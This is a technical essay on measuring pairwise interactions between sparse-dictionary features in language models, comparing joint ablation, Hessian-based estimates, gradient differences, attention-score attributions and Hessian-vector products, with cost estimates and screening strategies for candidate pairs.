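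The reason to restore the original MLPs is that interactions measured through a transcoder may differ from those in the original model. When Ameisen and colleagues perturbed the original model and its transcoder-based replacement in the same way, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4, and the discrepancy grew over further layers. An interaction is a difference between such effects, so its relative error could well be larger.

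The argument against using the original MLPs is that they bring back the mixing that transcoders were meant to remove, since every neuron can combine every feature that feeds it. Bushnaq and colleagues give some reason to think this mixing is manageable. They split the weights of a small four-layer language model into simple pieces and scored pairs of pieces by how strongly they connect to the same neurons and how often they are active together. In the first MLP, most scores were far below a piece's score with itself. Most large scores were within groups of related pieces or involved a few pieces that interact with nearly everything. They also argue that training discourages interactions between unrelated circuits, which would otherwise corrupt each other's results. But the second MLP had many more interactions, and the score, which they call crude, doesn't measure any effect on the output.

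### A threshold worked by hand

Thresholds deserve the most care, because they produce strong interactions that the Hessian misses. Take

$$F = \mathrm{ReLU}(3m_1 + 3m_2 - 4),$$

where $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ is $x$ if $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise. Each feature supplies 3 units and the threshold is 4, so neither is enough alone. With both on the metric is 2, and in the other three runs it is 0. The interaction is $2 - 0 - 0 + 0 = 2$.

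Near the prompt, where both mask entries are 1, the function is $3m_1 + 3m_2 - 4$. Its second derivatives are all zero, so the Hessian estimate is 0. The gradient is 3 for each feature, so the second-order formula predicts that removing both lowers the metric from 2 to −4. The metric actually falls to 0.

All of the curvature lies on the threshold line $3m_1 + 3m_2 = 4$, which crosses the unit square but doesn't touch the corner where the Hessian is measured. Janizek and colleagues point out that this is a general problem with ReLU networks, which consist of flat pieces joined at creases, so Hessian-based methods find no interactions in them.

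### Smoothing the threshold

Their remedy is to replace each ReLU with the softplus function,

$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(x) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(1 + e^{\beta x}\right),$$

which rounds off the corner. A larger $\beta$ gives a sharper bend that is closer to the ReLU. The network needs no retraining.

Applying it to the example shows a limitation. The middle column is the Hessian at the prompt, and the last column is the interaction we would measure with four ablation runs of the smoothed model.

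| $\beta$ | Hessian at the prompt | Interaction in the smoothed model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 0.94 | 1.52 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 1.88 |
| 10 | 0.0000002 | 2.00 |

A bend gentle enough to produce curvature at the prompt also changes the function, while a sharp bend keeps the function accurate but leaves almost no curvature there. Across all values of $\beta$, the Hessian at the prompt reaches at most about 1.0, half of the true interaction. Smoothing works much better when combined with averaging, as in Integrated Hessians, because an average over the whole square recovers the last column. A smoother function is also easier to average. For a single softplus unit, Janizek and colleagues prove a bound on the number of points needed for a given accuracy, and the bound grows with $\beta^2$.

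Other smooth substitutes have the same trade-off. *H-Sets* (2026), which finds groups of interacting features in image classifiers, replaces softplus with a function based on $\sqrt{z^2 + 0.001}$ because the resulting explanations were less noisy. This function's curvature is concentrated within a few hundredths of the threshold, so the Hessian would be about 0.001 in the example, where the input is 2 units above the threshold.

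A softmax probability can show an interaction between features that act independently, because the softmax adds curvature that isn't part of the mechanism. *SmoothHess* (2023) notes that softmax probabilities have higher derivatives even in a ReLU network, whereas logits and internal neurons need smoothing. Avoiding smoothing by using probabilities therefore mixes the softmax's curvature into the measurement. Suppose two independent features each add 2 to a logit difference that starts at 0. The probability of the favoured token is 0.98 with both on, 0.88 with one and 0.50 with neither, so the interaction is $0.98 - 0.88 - 0.88 + 0.50 = -0.28$. The features look redundant only because a probability can't go above 1. Measured on the logit difference, their interaction is $4 - 2 - 2 + 0 = 0$.

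### Gradient differences after one ablation

Another remedy is to actually make one of the two changes and use a derivative only to estimate the effect of the other. In the ReLU example, the gradient for feature 1 is 3 at the prompt. Ablating feature 2 reduces the ReLU's input to $3 - 4 = -1$, so the gradient for feature 1 becomes 0. The difference is 3, which correctly indicates a strong positive interaction but overstates its size.

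The error comes from measuring the slope only at $m_1 = 1$. With feature 2 on, the slope is 0 when $m_1$ is below 1/3 and 3 when it is above, so the average slope from $m_1 = 0$ to $m_1 = 1$ is 2. With feature 2 off, the slope is always 0. The difference between these averages is 2, which is the exact interaction.

The idea comes from genomics. *Discovering epistatic feature interactions from neural network models of regulatory DNA sequences* presents Deep Feature Interaction Maps, which record how the importance scores of all positions in a DNA sequence change when one position changes. Janizek and colleagues object that the method only works for inputs with a few discrete values. Ablations use an on/off mask, which has only two values, so the objection doesn't apply to them.

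One ablation and one backward pass give the difference for every partner of the ablated feature at once. For 3,000 active features, that means 3,000 forward and 3,000 backward passes. At 100 forward passes a second, with a backward pass taking as long as two forward ones, all 4.5 million pairs take about 90 seconds, compared with 12.5 hours for one forward pass per pair. Averaging the slopes loses this advantage because each pair needs several runs of its own, with only $m_1$ changing. A direct joint ablation is exact and needs only one new run per pair, so there is little reason to use anything else for a pair that matters.

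The result can also depend on which feature is ablated. For $F = m_1^2 m_2$, ablating feature 2 and taking the gradient for feature 1 gives 2, while ablating feature 1 and taking the gradient for feature 2 gives 1, which is the true interaction. The full set of 3,000 runs contains both numbers for every pair, so comparing them requires no extra runs. If they disagree, at least one of them is wrong.

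Agreement is no guarantee, and redundancy is where it can fail completely. Consider

$$F = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - 2m_1 - 2m_2).$$

The ReLU is a default feature that lowers the metric unless feature 1 or feature 2 suppresses it. The metric is 0 when both features are off and 1 otherwise, so their interaction is −1. At the prompt, the gradient for feature 1 is 0. It is still 0 after ablating feature 2, because feature 1 alone suppresses the default feature more strongly than needed to turn it off. The gradient difference is therefore 0, whichever of the two features is ablated. Averaging the gradients over $m_1$ would give −1, as would direct ablation.

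Ameisen and colleagues found a mechanism of this general kind in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where features for a known entity suppress "can't answer" features. The suppressed features are inactive on the prompt, so an attribution graph leaves them out by default. An ablation experiment that recomputes only the active features would also miss the interaction. Ameisen and colleagues suggest looking for inactive features that a single ablation would switch on, but this search would miss a feature with two redundant suppressors, because both would have to be ablated.

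### Jumps

Many dictionaries, including those of Ameisen and colleagues, use a JumpReLU instead of a ReLU. *Jumping Ahead* (2024), which introduced it to sparse autoencoders, uses a threshold $\theta$ to separate deciding whether a feature is active from estimating how active it is. The output is 0 when the pre-activation is below $\theta$ and equals the pre-activation when it is above $\theta$, so the output jumps from 0 to $\theta$ at the threshold.

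With a pre-activation of $3m_1 + 3m_2$ and a threshold of 4, the output is 6 with both features on and 0 otherwise, so the interaction is 6. The gradients are the same as in the ReLU example, so the simple gradient difference is again 3 and the averaged difference is again 2. The averaged difference is too small by 4, which is the height of the jump at the threshold. The slope is 0 just below the threshold and 3 just above it, and neither value depends on the height of the jump, so sampling the gradient at more points doesn't help.

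Training a JumpReLU runs into the same obstacle, because the loss gives no gradient for $\theta$. *Jumping Ahead* and *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025), which trains sparse autoencoders on medical text, therefore use an artificial derivative with respect to $\theta$ within a small window around the threshold. These pseudo-derivatives are useful for training, but they depend on the chosen width of the window and don't measure the effect of an ablation. A researcher who differentiates code written for training should check which derivative it returns. One can measure the jump by replacing the step with a steep smooth curve and averaging over the square, or by ablating both features.

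### Attention scores

Attention is the one place where pair terms come almost for free. An attention head decides how much information to copy from one token to another by computing a score from the residual stream at the receiving token (the query) and at the source token (the key). Before the softmax, the score is a product of the two sides:

$$\text{score} = x_q^\top W_{QK}\, x_k .$$

If a sparse dictionary writes each side as a sum of features plus a bias and an error, multiplying out gives one term for every query feature $i$ and key feature $j$,

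$$a_i\,a_j\; d_i^\top W_{QK}\, d_j ,$$

where $d_i$ and $d_j$ are the features' directions in the residual stream. Putting a mask entry on each feature multiplies the term by $m_i m_j$, which is the AND function, so the Hessian gives the exact interaction. A researcher can compute it directly from the weights and activations, with no ablations and no backward pass. The terms add up to the full score, along with those that involve biases and errors. A feature on one side multiplied by the bias on the other is a single effect and not a pair.

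*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) calls these terms QK attributions and uses them to explain why a model attends to a particular token. Attribution graphs that hold attention fixed leave this out. When Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", the graph attributes the answer to the earlier "Sally" token but doesn't show why the model attended to it. In a variant with "Aunt Mary Sue", the attention scores include a term that pairs a "Mary" feature on the query side with a "token after Mary" feature on the key side. Ge and colleagues found the same kind of pair in GPT-2, on a text that mentions "WebM" twice. A feature for "Web" pairs with a feature for "the previous token was Web", and the model copies the "M".

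The terms can also be negative. When Haiku is asked whether a banana is yellow, the scores of some heads rise if the stated property fits, and the scores of others rise if it doesn't. Pairing "yellow" with "banana" raises the scores of the first group and lowers those of the second, and pairing "red" with "banana" does the opposite. When Kamath and colleagues strengthened the "red" feature and weakened the "yellow" feature on the query side of these heads, the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". This is good evidence that the scores affect the output, although changing two features at once doesn't isolate the effect of either pair.

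If the model normalises the residual stream before the head, computing the terms requires passing the features through a linear approximation of that step. With rotary position embeddings, which many models use to represent word order, the matrix between the two features also depends on their positions.

A bigger limitation is that QK attribution measures effects on attention scores, not on attention weights. The softmax turns the scores for all source tokens into weights that sum to 1, so a token's weight also depends on the other tokens' scores. For example, a pair of features might raise one token's score from 0 to 2 when there is one other source token. If the other token's score is 0, the weight on the first token rises from 0.50 to 0.88. If the other token's score is 8, the weight rises from 0.0003 to 0.0025. The QK attribution is 2 in both cases. If a query feature raises the scores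 of all source tokens equally, the weights don't change. Kamath and colleagues can inspect the scores for competing tokens, but they have no automatic way to pick out the ones that matter.

The score also excludes the effect on the output, which depends on what the head copies and on what later layers do with it. Kamath and colleagues partly addressed this by computing how much each head contributes to each edge of the graph. The number of routes through successive heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features, so they made the computation practical by replacing transcoders with sparse autoencoders at every layer. However, they computed these contributions with the attention pattern held fixed, so the contributions don't measure what would happen if a pair of features changed the pattern.

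Other heads may also compensate. To change the model's answer in the "Aunt Sally" example, Kamath and colleagues had to alter roughly 3% to 10% of all heads, but fewer than half as many when they held the remaining heads' attention patterns fixed. They suspect that heads in later layers start attending to the token when earlier ones stop. The interaction between two features on the final answer therefore depends on whether other heads' attention patterns can change, even when the two features' term in a particular attention score stays the same. Differentiating the metric itself, with all attention patterns allowed to vary, includes the softmax, the copied information and the smooth part of the later heads' response, but it requires second derivatives through the whole model.

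## Computing interactions with Hessian-vector products

With 3,000 active features, the Hessian has nine million entries, and each off-diagonal entry estimates the interaction between one pair of features. A Hessian-vector product multiplies this matrix by a chosen vector $v$ without constructing the matrix. If $v$ is 1 for a single feature and 0 for the rest, the result is that feature's column of the Hessian, which contains its interactions with all the other features. The computation being differentiated must let some part of the model respond to changes in the features, because otherwise every product is zero.

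### One product for each feature

The procedure has five steps.

1. Run the model on the prompt and record the activation $a_i$ of every active feature.
2. Multiply each activation by a mask entry $m_i$ and set every entry to 1. This leaves the output unchanged but makes the metric $F$ a function of $n$ mask entries.
3. Compute the gradient $g = \nabla F(m)$ with a forward and a backward pass, keeping a record of the operations so that the software can differentiate the gradient as well.
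4. Choose a vector $v$ with one number per feature, and form the dot product $g\cdot v$, which is a single number.
5. Differentiate that number with respect to the mask, with another backward pass.

Since $v$ is constant, entry $j$ of the result is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial m_j}\sum_i v_i\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial m_i} = \sum_i H_{ji}\,v_i,$$

which is entry $j$ of $Hv$. JAX's *The Autodiff Cookbook*, a tutorial for a Python library that computes derivatives, implements steps 3 to 5 in one line of code. Backpropagation is efficient for functions with a single number as output, and both derivatives here are of that kind.

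For example, the gradient of $F = 2m_1m_2 - m_2m_3$ is $(2m_2,\; 2m_1 - m_3,\; -m_2)$. With $v = (0,1,0)$, the dot product of the gradient with $v$ is $2m_1 - m_3$, and the gradient of that is $(2, 0, -1)$, the Hessian column for feature 2. Feature 2 has an interaction of 2 with feature 1 and −1 with feature 3, and the 0 in the middle is its own second derivative. With $v = (1,0,1)$, the result is $(0,1,0)$, the sum of the columns for features 1 and 3. The 1 in the middle is $2 - 1$, the sum of feature 2's two interactions, so this product doesn't give either one separately.

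Repeating steps 4 and 5 for each feature takes $n$ products and gives the whole Hessian, as *The EM algorithm and the Laplace Approximation* (2014) also notes. Each of the $n(n-1)/2$ pairs appears twice, once in each feature's column. The two copies should agree up to rounding error, so comparing them checks the code without extra products. They can disagree if the backward pass uses an artificial derivative, such as the ones for training JumpReLU thresholds.

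In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, a study of second-order corrections to first-order attribution, Zhang and Wang (2026) state that measuring the joint terms would take on the order of $n^2$ products. This is too high by a factor of $n$, because there are about $n^2$ numbers to find and each product returns $n$ of them. The same is true for the attention heads they study, where patching head $i$ changes a vector of activations by $\delta_i$. If $v$ contains $\delta_i$ in the entries for head $i$ and zeros elsewhere, the product gives $H_{ji}\delta_i$ for every other head $j$. A dot product with $\delta_j$, which takes very little compute, then gives the joint term for that pair.

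*Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) describes a purely forward method that computes one number, $u^\top H v$, from each pair of vectors $u$ and $v$. This method would need $n^2$ runs, one for each pair of features. Using a backward pass reduces the number of runs because it returns the derivatives with respect to all the mask entries together.

Clamping only the downstream member of a pair keeps the weight of the edge between them out of the interaction, and it fits this procedure well. To compute the column for feature $j$, the software treats $j$'s activation as a constant times $m_j$ and recomputes everything else. The column then contains $j$'s interactions with every earlier feature, and the columns for later features contain their interactions with $j$. The total is still $n$ products, whereas under direct ablation this rule doubles the number of new runs per pair. However,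 the software must now compute a separate gradient for each column instead of reusing one for every $v$. Comparing the two copies of a pair also no longer checks the computation, because they now come from different functions.

### Pearlmutter's method

Barak Pearlmutter published the fast method for these products in 1994. It starts from the fact that $Hv$ is the rate at which the gradient changes as the mask moves in the direction $v$:

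$$Hv = \lim_{\epsilon\to 0}\frac{\nabla F(m+\epsilon v)-\nabla F(m)}{\epsilon}.$$

Pearlmutter's method computes the Hessian-vector product by differentiating the gradient computation exactly, so it doesn't require a step size. The product can also be approximated by subtracting the gradients at two nearby points and dividing by the step size $\epsilon$, but the accuracy then depends on $\epsilon$. A small $\epsilon$ magnifies rounding errors because the two gradients are nearly equal, while a large one makes the difference a less accurate approximation of the derivative.

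If $v$ picks out one feature and $\epsilon = -1$, the feature is fully ablated and the fraction in the formula is exactly the resulting gradient difference. The Hessian-vector product equals this difference when the gradient changes at a constant rate as the feature is ablated.

There are three standard ways to organise the calculation. The five steps above are reverse-over-reverse, since they use backpropagation twice. Forward-over-reverse replaces the last backward pass with forward-mode differentiation, which computes each number's rate of change as the mask moves in the direction $v$. In the example, the gradient at the prompt is $(2, 1, -1)$. As $m_2$ changes, the gradient's entries change at rates $(2, 0, -1)$, which is the Hessian column for feature 2. Reverse-over-forward computes the metric's rate of change in the direction $v$ and then backpropagates through it. The survey *Automatic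 differentiation in machine learning* (2015) describes this method.

All three methods give the same answer but use different amounts of memory. A backward pass needs the intermediate values of the computation it differentiates, so reverse-over-reverse has to store those of both the model and the gradient computation. Forward mode can discard each rate of change after using it. The JAX documentation therefore recommends forward-over-reverse. For reverse mode, *Meta-Learning with Implicit Gradients* (2019) assumes that a Hessian-vector product takes at most twice the memory of a gradient.

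In theory, a Hessian-vector product takes about 12 times as long as computing the function, according to *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning*, or about four times as long, according to a 2024 benchmark from ICLR Blogposts. Neither figure depends on the number of features, which matters more than the exact multiple. *The Hessian of tall-skinny networks is easy to invert* (2026) shows that the time grows in proportion to depth in networks that are a simple chain of layers.

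That benchmark's measurements are more useful for planning. On an A100 GPU, a complete Hessian-vector product took two to three times as long as a gradient in JAX, for an image network, a vision transformer and the language model BERT. In PyTorch, it took four to five times as long for the two transformers, and forward-over-reverse was unexpectedly slower than reverse-over-reverse. The benchmark's explanation is that PyTorch's functional tools were immature at the time, so the gap may since have narrowed. The benchmark also differentiates with respect to the network's weights. A mask has far fewer entries, so differentiating with respect to a mask may be somewhat faster.

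The next table applies these ratios to 3,000 active features on the hardware assumed earlier (100 forward passes a second).

| Method | Amount of work | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Joint ablation of every pair | 4,498,500 forward passes | 12.5 hours |
| Gradient after each single ablation | 3,000 gradients | 90 seconds |
| One product per feature, JAX ratio | 3,000 products | 3 to 4.5 minutes |
| One product per feature, PyTorch ratio | 3,000 products | 6 to 7.5 minutes |
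| One product per pair, JAX ratio | 4,498,500 products | 75 to 112 hours |

With one Hessian-vector product per feature, the method is at least 160 times faster than jointly ablating every pair in JAX. If each pair needed its own product, it would be at least six times slower than joint ablation and not worth using. Keeping the first gradient and differentiating it repeatedly could save more time, provided that all the Hessian columns come from the same function.

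The gradient difference is even faster and catches some thresholds that the product misses, so it is probably the better choice for a complete set of columns. The product's main advantage is that it is linear in $v$, so a weighted sum of features gives exactly the same weighted sum of their columns. This makes it possible to probe many features together with random vectors. Ablating many features together doesn't have this property, because each ablation changes the background for the others.

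### Batching and memory

Every column starts from the same prompt, so the software can compute many of them in parallel, for instance with JAX's `vmap` function. In JAX's own example, with 1,200 inputs, one forward-over-reverse product took 3.11 milliseconds, and computing the full Hessian and multiplying by it took 38.5 milliseconds. So 1,200 columns took about 12 times as long as one. A language model will gain much less from computing columns in parallel, because the example is so small that fixed overheads probably account for most of the time, whereas a single pass through a large model already keeps the hardware busy.

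Memory limits the size of a batch because each vector needs its own set of rates of change. Storing these for 100 vectors takes roughly 100 times as much memory as storing them for one. A researcher can process the 3,000 columns in 30 batches of 100, or in smaller batches if the model is large, without changing the result.

Attention causes a more awkward problem. For a prompt of $N$ tokens, each head has an $N \times N$ table of attention weights. Most software avoids storing these tables by using a fused kernel such as FlashAttention, a single GPU program that computes the weights in small blocks and discards them. These kernels have a hand-written backward pass that PyTorch has no rule for differentiating. In the forum thread *RuntimeError*, a user got the resulting error when trying to compute Hessian-vector products for a GPT model.

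The simplest fix is to switch to PyTorch's "math" version of attention, which stores the tables and supports second derivatives. *FlashBoB* (Givans, Crawshaw and Liu, 2026) introduces a fused kernel of the same name that computes the exact second derivative without storing the tables. The paper compares the resources the two methods use on one attention layer the size of those in GPT-2 Small, with four prompts at once.

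| Tokens per prompt | Math version | FlashBoB |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 1.8 ms | 0.9 ms |
| 1,024 | 17.7 ms | 2.6 ms |
| 4,096 | 266 ms | 26 ms |
| 8,192 | Out of memory | 95 ms |

The math version is fast enough for attribution graphs, which usually explain prompts of tens of tokens. The fused kernel helps with long prompts. In complete second-order steps on Llama 3.2 1B with 4,096 tokens, it reduced the time from 653 to 247 milliseconds and the memory from 152.5 to 39.8 GiB. The released version doesn't support sliding windows combined with grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share the same keys and values, so it can't handle Gemma-2, which uses both.

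The new kernel is for reverse-over-reverse. For forward mode, *Channel Match* (2026), a paper on generating 3D objects, provides a fused kernel that computes the rate of change of attention's output in memory proportional to the number of tokens. It computes only this first derivative, but forward-over-reverse also needs the rate of change of the backward pass. A researcher who holds the attention patterns fixed needs neither kernel, because attention then just multiplies by constants.

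Models often run in 16-bit arithmetic, which is usually precise enough for an output but leaves few accurate digits for a small interaction. Zhang and Wang keep their gradients in 32-bit precision even where the rest of the model uses lower precision.

### The limit set by the model's width

In principle, there can be fewer independent columns than features. Suppose that $n$ features write to the residual stream at the same layer and position. They affect the metric only through their sum, $x = \sum_i m_i a_i d_i$, which is a vector with as many entries as the model's width $d$. By the chain rule,

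$$H = B^\top G B,$$

where $G$ is the $d \times d$ matrix of second derivatives with respect to $x$, and column $i$ of $B$ is $a_i d_i$. The rank of $H$, which is the number of independent columns, can therefore be at most $d$. If $n$ is larger than $d$, a researcher can use $d$ products to find $G$ and get every pair by matrix multiplication.

For dictionary features, $n$ is usually much smaller than the model's width. Gemma-2 (2B) has a width of 2,304. The largest dictionary for Claude 3.5 Haiku has an average of 235 active features per token, so if a Gemma dictionary were similar, one product per feature would take 235 products at each position instead of 2,304. This comparison understates the difference, because the 235 features are spread over all the layers. Each of Gemma-2 (2B)'s 26 layers has its own residual stream vector at that position, so a width bound that covers them all is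 $26 \times 2{,}304 = 59{,}904$.

The bound does help with MLP neurons, which are nearly all active. Each MLP in Gemma-2 (2B) has 9,216 neurons, four times the width, so going through the residual stream would reduce the number of products by a factor of four. The Hessian for dictionary features may also have a much lower rank than the number of features, but that would depend on the particular prompt, and the width doesn't guarantee it.

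### Correcting the effect of a single component

So far, the products have served to find pair terms. Zhang and Wang use them to improve first-order attribution for one component at a time, and their results are the best available evidence on how well second derivatives work inside language models. If patching changes a component's activation from $a$ to $a+\delta$, the metric $M$ changes by

$$M(a+\delta)-M(a) = \nabla M\cdot\delta + \tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\delta + \text{remainder}.$$

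First-order attribution estimates the effect of a patch $\delta$ as $\nabla M\cdot\delta$. The second-order correction adds $\frac12\delta^\top H\delta$, which requires one Hessian-vector product, $H\delta$, and a dot product with $\delta$. When the patch ablates feature $i$, this correction is the diagonal term $\frac12 H_{ii}$. On Pythia-410M, the correction increased the time per prompt from 0.8 to 2.2 seconds.

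Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of a component's own activation function, which might take less compute to use, is a poor substitute for the curvature of the metric. For MLP neurons in three model families, the metric's curvature was 2 to 66 times as large as the activation function's, and the two were almost uncorrelated ($r = 0.04$). Most of the metric's curvature comes from how the rest of the network responds to a change in the component. Corrections based on the activation function alone had errors above 750%, far worse than no correction.

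The correction can also make the estimate worse when the patch is large. If $F = m^5$, ablating the feature from $m = 1$ to $m = 0$ lowers the metric by 1, but the first-order estimate is −5. The second derivative at the prompt is 20, so the correction adds half of that, 10, and gives +5, which is further from the true value and has the wrong sign.

Zhang and Wang's solution is to divide the patch into $K$ equal steps and recompute both derivatives at the start of each one:

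$$\hat\Delta_K = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[\nabla M(a_{k-1})\cdot\frac{\delta}{K} + \frac{1}{2K^2}\,\delta^\top H(a_{k-1})\,\delta\right],\qquad a_{k-1} = a+\frac{k-1}{K}\,\delta.$$

With five steps, the estimate for $m^5$ is −0.85. If the second derivative changes smoothly along the path, the worst-case error falls in proportion to $1/K^2$, while the amount of computation grows in proportion to $K$.

They tested this mainly on attention heads. Their main measure, the top-5 error, is the average absolute error of the estimates for the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. In the table, IOI (indirect object identification) is the task with John and Mary, and the factual task is to complete a true statement. They compared against Integrated Gradients, computed along the path from $a$ to $a+\delta$, and an adaptation of Integrated Hessians.

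| Model and task | First-order | One step | Five steps | Integrated Gradients | Integrated Hessians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.07% | 12.00% | 2.97% | 3.30% | 10.15% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.34% | 47.48% | 18.03% | 17.26% | 22.22% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.78% | 8.42% | 3.54% | Not run | Not run |
| Gemma-2 (2B), factual | 51.71% | 43.16% | 40.66% | 40.57% | 44.41% |

One step greatly reduces the error on Llama-3.1-8B but more than doubles it on Pythia-410M, as in the $m^5$ example. Five steps bring the Pythia-410M error down to slightly below the first-order figure. On the factual task, none of the methods gets the error below 40%. The results for Llama-3.1-8B on factual prompts are similar, with an error of 53.19% before correction and 48.69% after five steps. The share of the error removed by using second derivatives along the path therefore ranges from hardly any to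 nearly all.

The corrections aren't clearly better than Integrated Gradients either. When each method used ten backward passes per head, the five-step correction was statistically tied with Integrated Gradients on seven of nine tasks and did better on the other two. The similar results make sense because first derivatives at enough points along a path also capture the curvature along it.

The comparison with Integrated Hessians tests the effects of single heads, so it doesn't measure how well the method finds pairs, which is its purpose. Integrated Hessians was worse on all nine tasks, by 1.5 to 13.9 percentage points. Zhang and Wang attribute this to the method giving $\delta^\top H\delta$ a weight of 1/4 instead of the necessary 1/2. But the method's scores sum to the total change in the metric, so with only one feature, its single score should equal the exact effect. The shortfall suggests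 that their adaptation leaves out the first-derivative part of the diagonal score.

Most of these tests replace an activation with its value from another prompt. Attribution graphs more often use zero ablation. The one-step correction also works there, reducing the median error for heads from 13.2% to 2.2% on GPT-2's IOI task and from 19.2% to 4.1% on Gemma-2's factual task. The choice of metric had a modest effect. For neurons in the last layer of Pythia-410M, the correction removed 72% of the error when the metric was a logit and 62% when it was a log-probability, because the final softmax adds curvature.

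Better estimates also change which components look important. On GPT-2's IOI task, head 11 in layer 4 has the seventh-largest true effect, 0.765. First-order attribution estimates 0.174 and ranks it 27th. The correction raises the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. On a task where GPT-2 completes a year with a later one, a five-step correction increases the overlap between the estimated and true top five heads from 70.1% to 83.2%. The five-step correction also beats first-order attribution and a version of Integrated Gradients on both measures of circuit quality in five of six settings from a standard benchmark.

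### The reliability score

Zhang and Wang also use the correction to flag estimates that may be wrong. The reliability score is the size of the correction relative to the first-order estimate $\hat\Delta$:

$$\tilde R = \frac{|\delta^\top H\delta|}{2\,|\hat\Delta|}.$$

A score near 0 means the first-order estimate is probably fine, and a score near 1 means the correction is as large as the estimate. Despite the score's name, a high value means low reliability. For head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2, which first-order attribution ranked 27th instead of 7th, the score is $(0.404-0.174)/0.174 = 1.32$.

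On 3,600 heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, the score predicted large errors moderately well. A threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates with errors above 50%, but it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of those had such large errors. A component with a large error had a 70% chance of scoring higher than one without, but within each of the upper three quartiles of true effect, that chance was above 97% in every model tested.

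In selective correction, a researcher computes first-order estimates for all components and corrects only those with high scores. On GPT-2's IOI task, correcting the components with scores above 0.1 gave 97% of the improvement from correcting every component, with 28% of the computation. With a threshold of 0.3, selective correction changed 7% to 19% of components in three models and reduced the median error by 10% to 30%.

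The compute figure appears to leave out the compute needed for the scores themselves. The numerator of $\tilde R$ is twice the size of the one-step correction, so computing a component's score already gives its correction, and there is nothing to gain from applying the correction only to selected components. Selective correction makes more sense for deciding which components should get several steps.

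### The test on dictionary features

Zhang and Wang ran one test on sparse autoencoder features, using the residual stream at layers 5 and 9 of GPT-2 and 50 IOI prompts. They compared estimates with actual patching for about 2,500 features in each layer. (These totals may combine all the prompts, which would mean only about 50 features per prompt.)

| Layer | Features | First-order error | Corrected error | Reduction | First-order correlation |
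|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2,476 | 0.000048 | 0.000009 | 81.5% | 0.9999 |
| 9 | 2,500 | 0.000669 | 0.000097 | 85.5% | 0.9996 |

The first-order estimates already had a correlation of 0.9996 with the true effects, so despite the reductions, a researcher would have chosen practically the same features without the second derivative. One plausible reason is that a single dictionary feature is a small part of the residual stream, so patching it is a small change. The result supports first-order attribution of single features, at least in two layers of a small model on one task.

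The test doesn't show that pair interactions between these features are also tiny. The correction for a single feature uses only the diagonal of the Hessian, and the off-diagonal entries can be large even when the diagonal entries are small.

The function $F = m_1m_2$ is linear in each mask entry separately, so both diagonal terms are 0. The first-order estimate for each feature is −1, which is exactly right, and the reliability score is 0, but the pair interaction is 1. For a redundant pair, $F = m_1+m_2-m_1m_2$, the first-order estimates and the corrections are all 0. Zhang and Wang by convention flag any component with a first-order estimate of 0, but the corrected estimates for these two would still be 0, although removing them together lowers the metric by 1. The score works as intended in both cases, since it concerns the effect of patching one component alone.

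There is also a risk of mixing pair terms into the diagonal by accident. Zhang and Wang's appendix describes computing one product with the changes for all components in $v$ at once, and then reading off each component's correction from its own part of the result. This gives

$$\tfrac12\,\delta_i^\top (H\delta)_i = \tfrac12\,\delta_i^\top H_{ii}\,\delta_i + \tfrac12\sum_{j\neq i}\delta_i^\top H_{ij}\,\delta_j,$$

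which is the diagonal term plus half of the component's interactions with everything else. For $F = m_1m_2$, it would change the correct estimate of −1 for each feature to −0.5. The appendix credits this sharing with making the correction practical for Llama-3.1-8B, where Zhang and Wang estimate that Integrated Gradients would take about 25 GPU-days per task. The errors on that model still fell, so either the interactions between heads were small or the code separates the heads in some other way.

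A researcher can compute the exact diagonal with a separate Hessian-vector product for each feature. Those $n$ products also give all the pair terms, so anyone who corrects $n$ single effects this way can get the interactions with almost no extra computation by keeping the other $n-1$ entries of each product.

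## Choosing which pairs to examine

At 100 forward passes a second, jointly ablating all 4.5 million pairs among 3,000 active features takes 12.5 hours, but ablating 40,000 of them takes under seven minutes. The practical approach is therefore to pick candidate pairs with a fast screen and measure only those exactly. A screen should be judged mainly by the interacting pairs it misses, because those are never measured, while each non-interacting pair it keeps adds only one forward pass.

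### Pairs whose members matter on their own

The simplest screen ablates each feature separately and keeps pairs of features with large single effects. Statisticians call the principle behind this screen heredity or hierarchy. *A lasso for hierarchical interactions* (Bien, Taylor and Tibshirani, 2012) distinguishes two versions. Under strong hierarchy, a model can include an interaction only if both variables also have effects of their own. Under weak hierarchy, at least one of them must. If 300 of the 3,000 features have large single effects, the strong rule keeps 44,850 pairs, which take 7.5 minutes to ablate, and the weak rule keeps 854,850 pairs, which take 2.4 hours.

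Bien and colleagues cite the statistician David Cox's argument for hierarchy, that large single effects are more likely to come with appreciable interactions. Another argument is that hierarchical models reuse the same variables. When Bien and colleagues classified olive oils by their fatty acids, a hierarchical model with five terms used four acids on average, while an unrestricted one used six. An attribution graph with fewer features would be easier to interpret. Lim and Hastie also impose strong hierarchy in *Learning interactions through hierarchical group-lasso regularization* (2013). For large problems, they first screen for candidates and then select among them.

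A third argument exposes the weakness of the rule for ablations. A variable that interacts but has no effect of its own implies, in a phrase that Bien and colleagues quote, "a special position for the origin". In most data the zero point is arbitrary, and moving it makes the missing single effect appear. A mask has two natural zero points, everything off and everything on. Let $r_i = 1 - m_i$, so that $r_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is ablated. Then the two basic gates are

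| Gate | Starting from everything off | Starting from everything on |
|---|---|---|
| AND | $m_1m_2$ | $1 - r_1 - r_2 + r_1r_2$ |
| OR | $m_1 + m_2 - m_1m_2$ | $1 - r_1r_2$ |

Ablating one feature at a time from the full state finds both members of an AND pair but neither member of an OR pair. Restoring one feature at a time from the empty state does the reverse. Weak hierarchy, which requires only one member of a pair to have a nonzero single effect, doesn't help because both single effects are zero in the pairs that each method misses.

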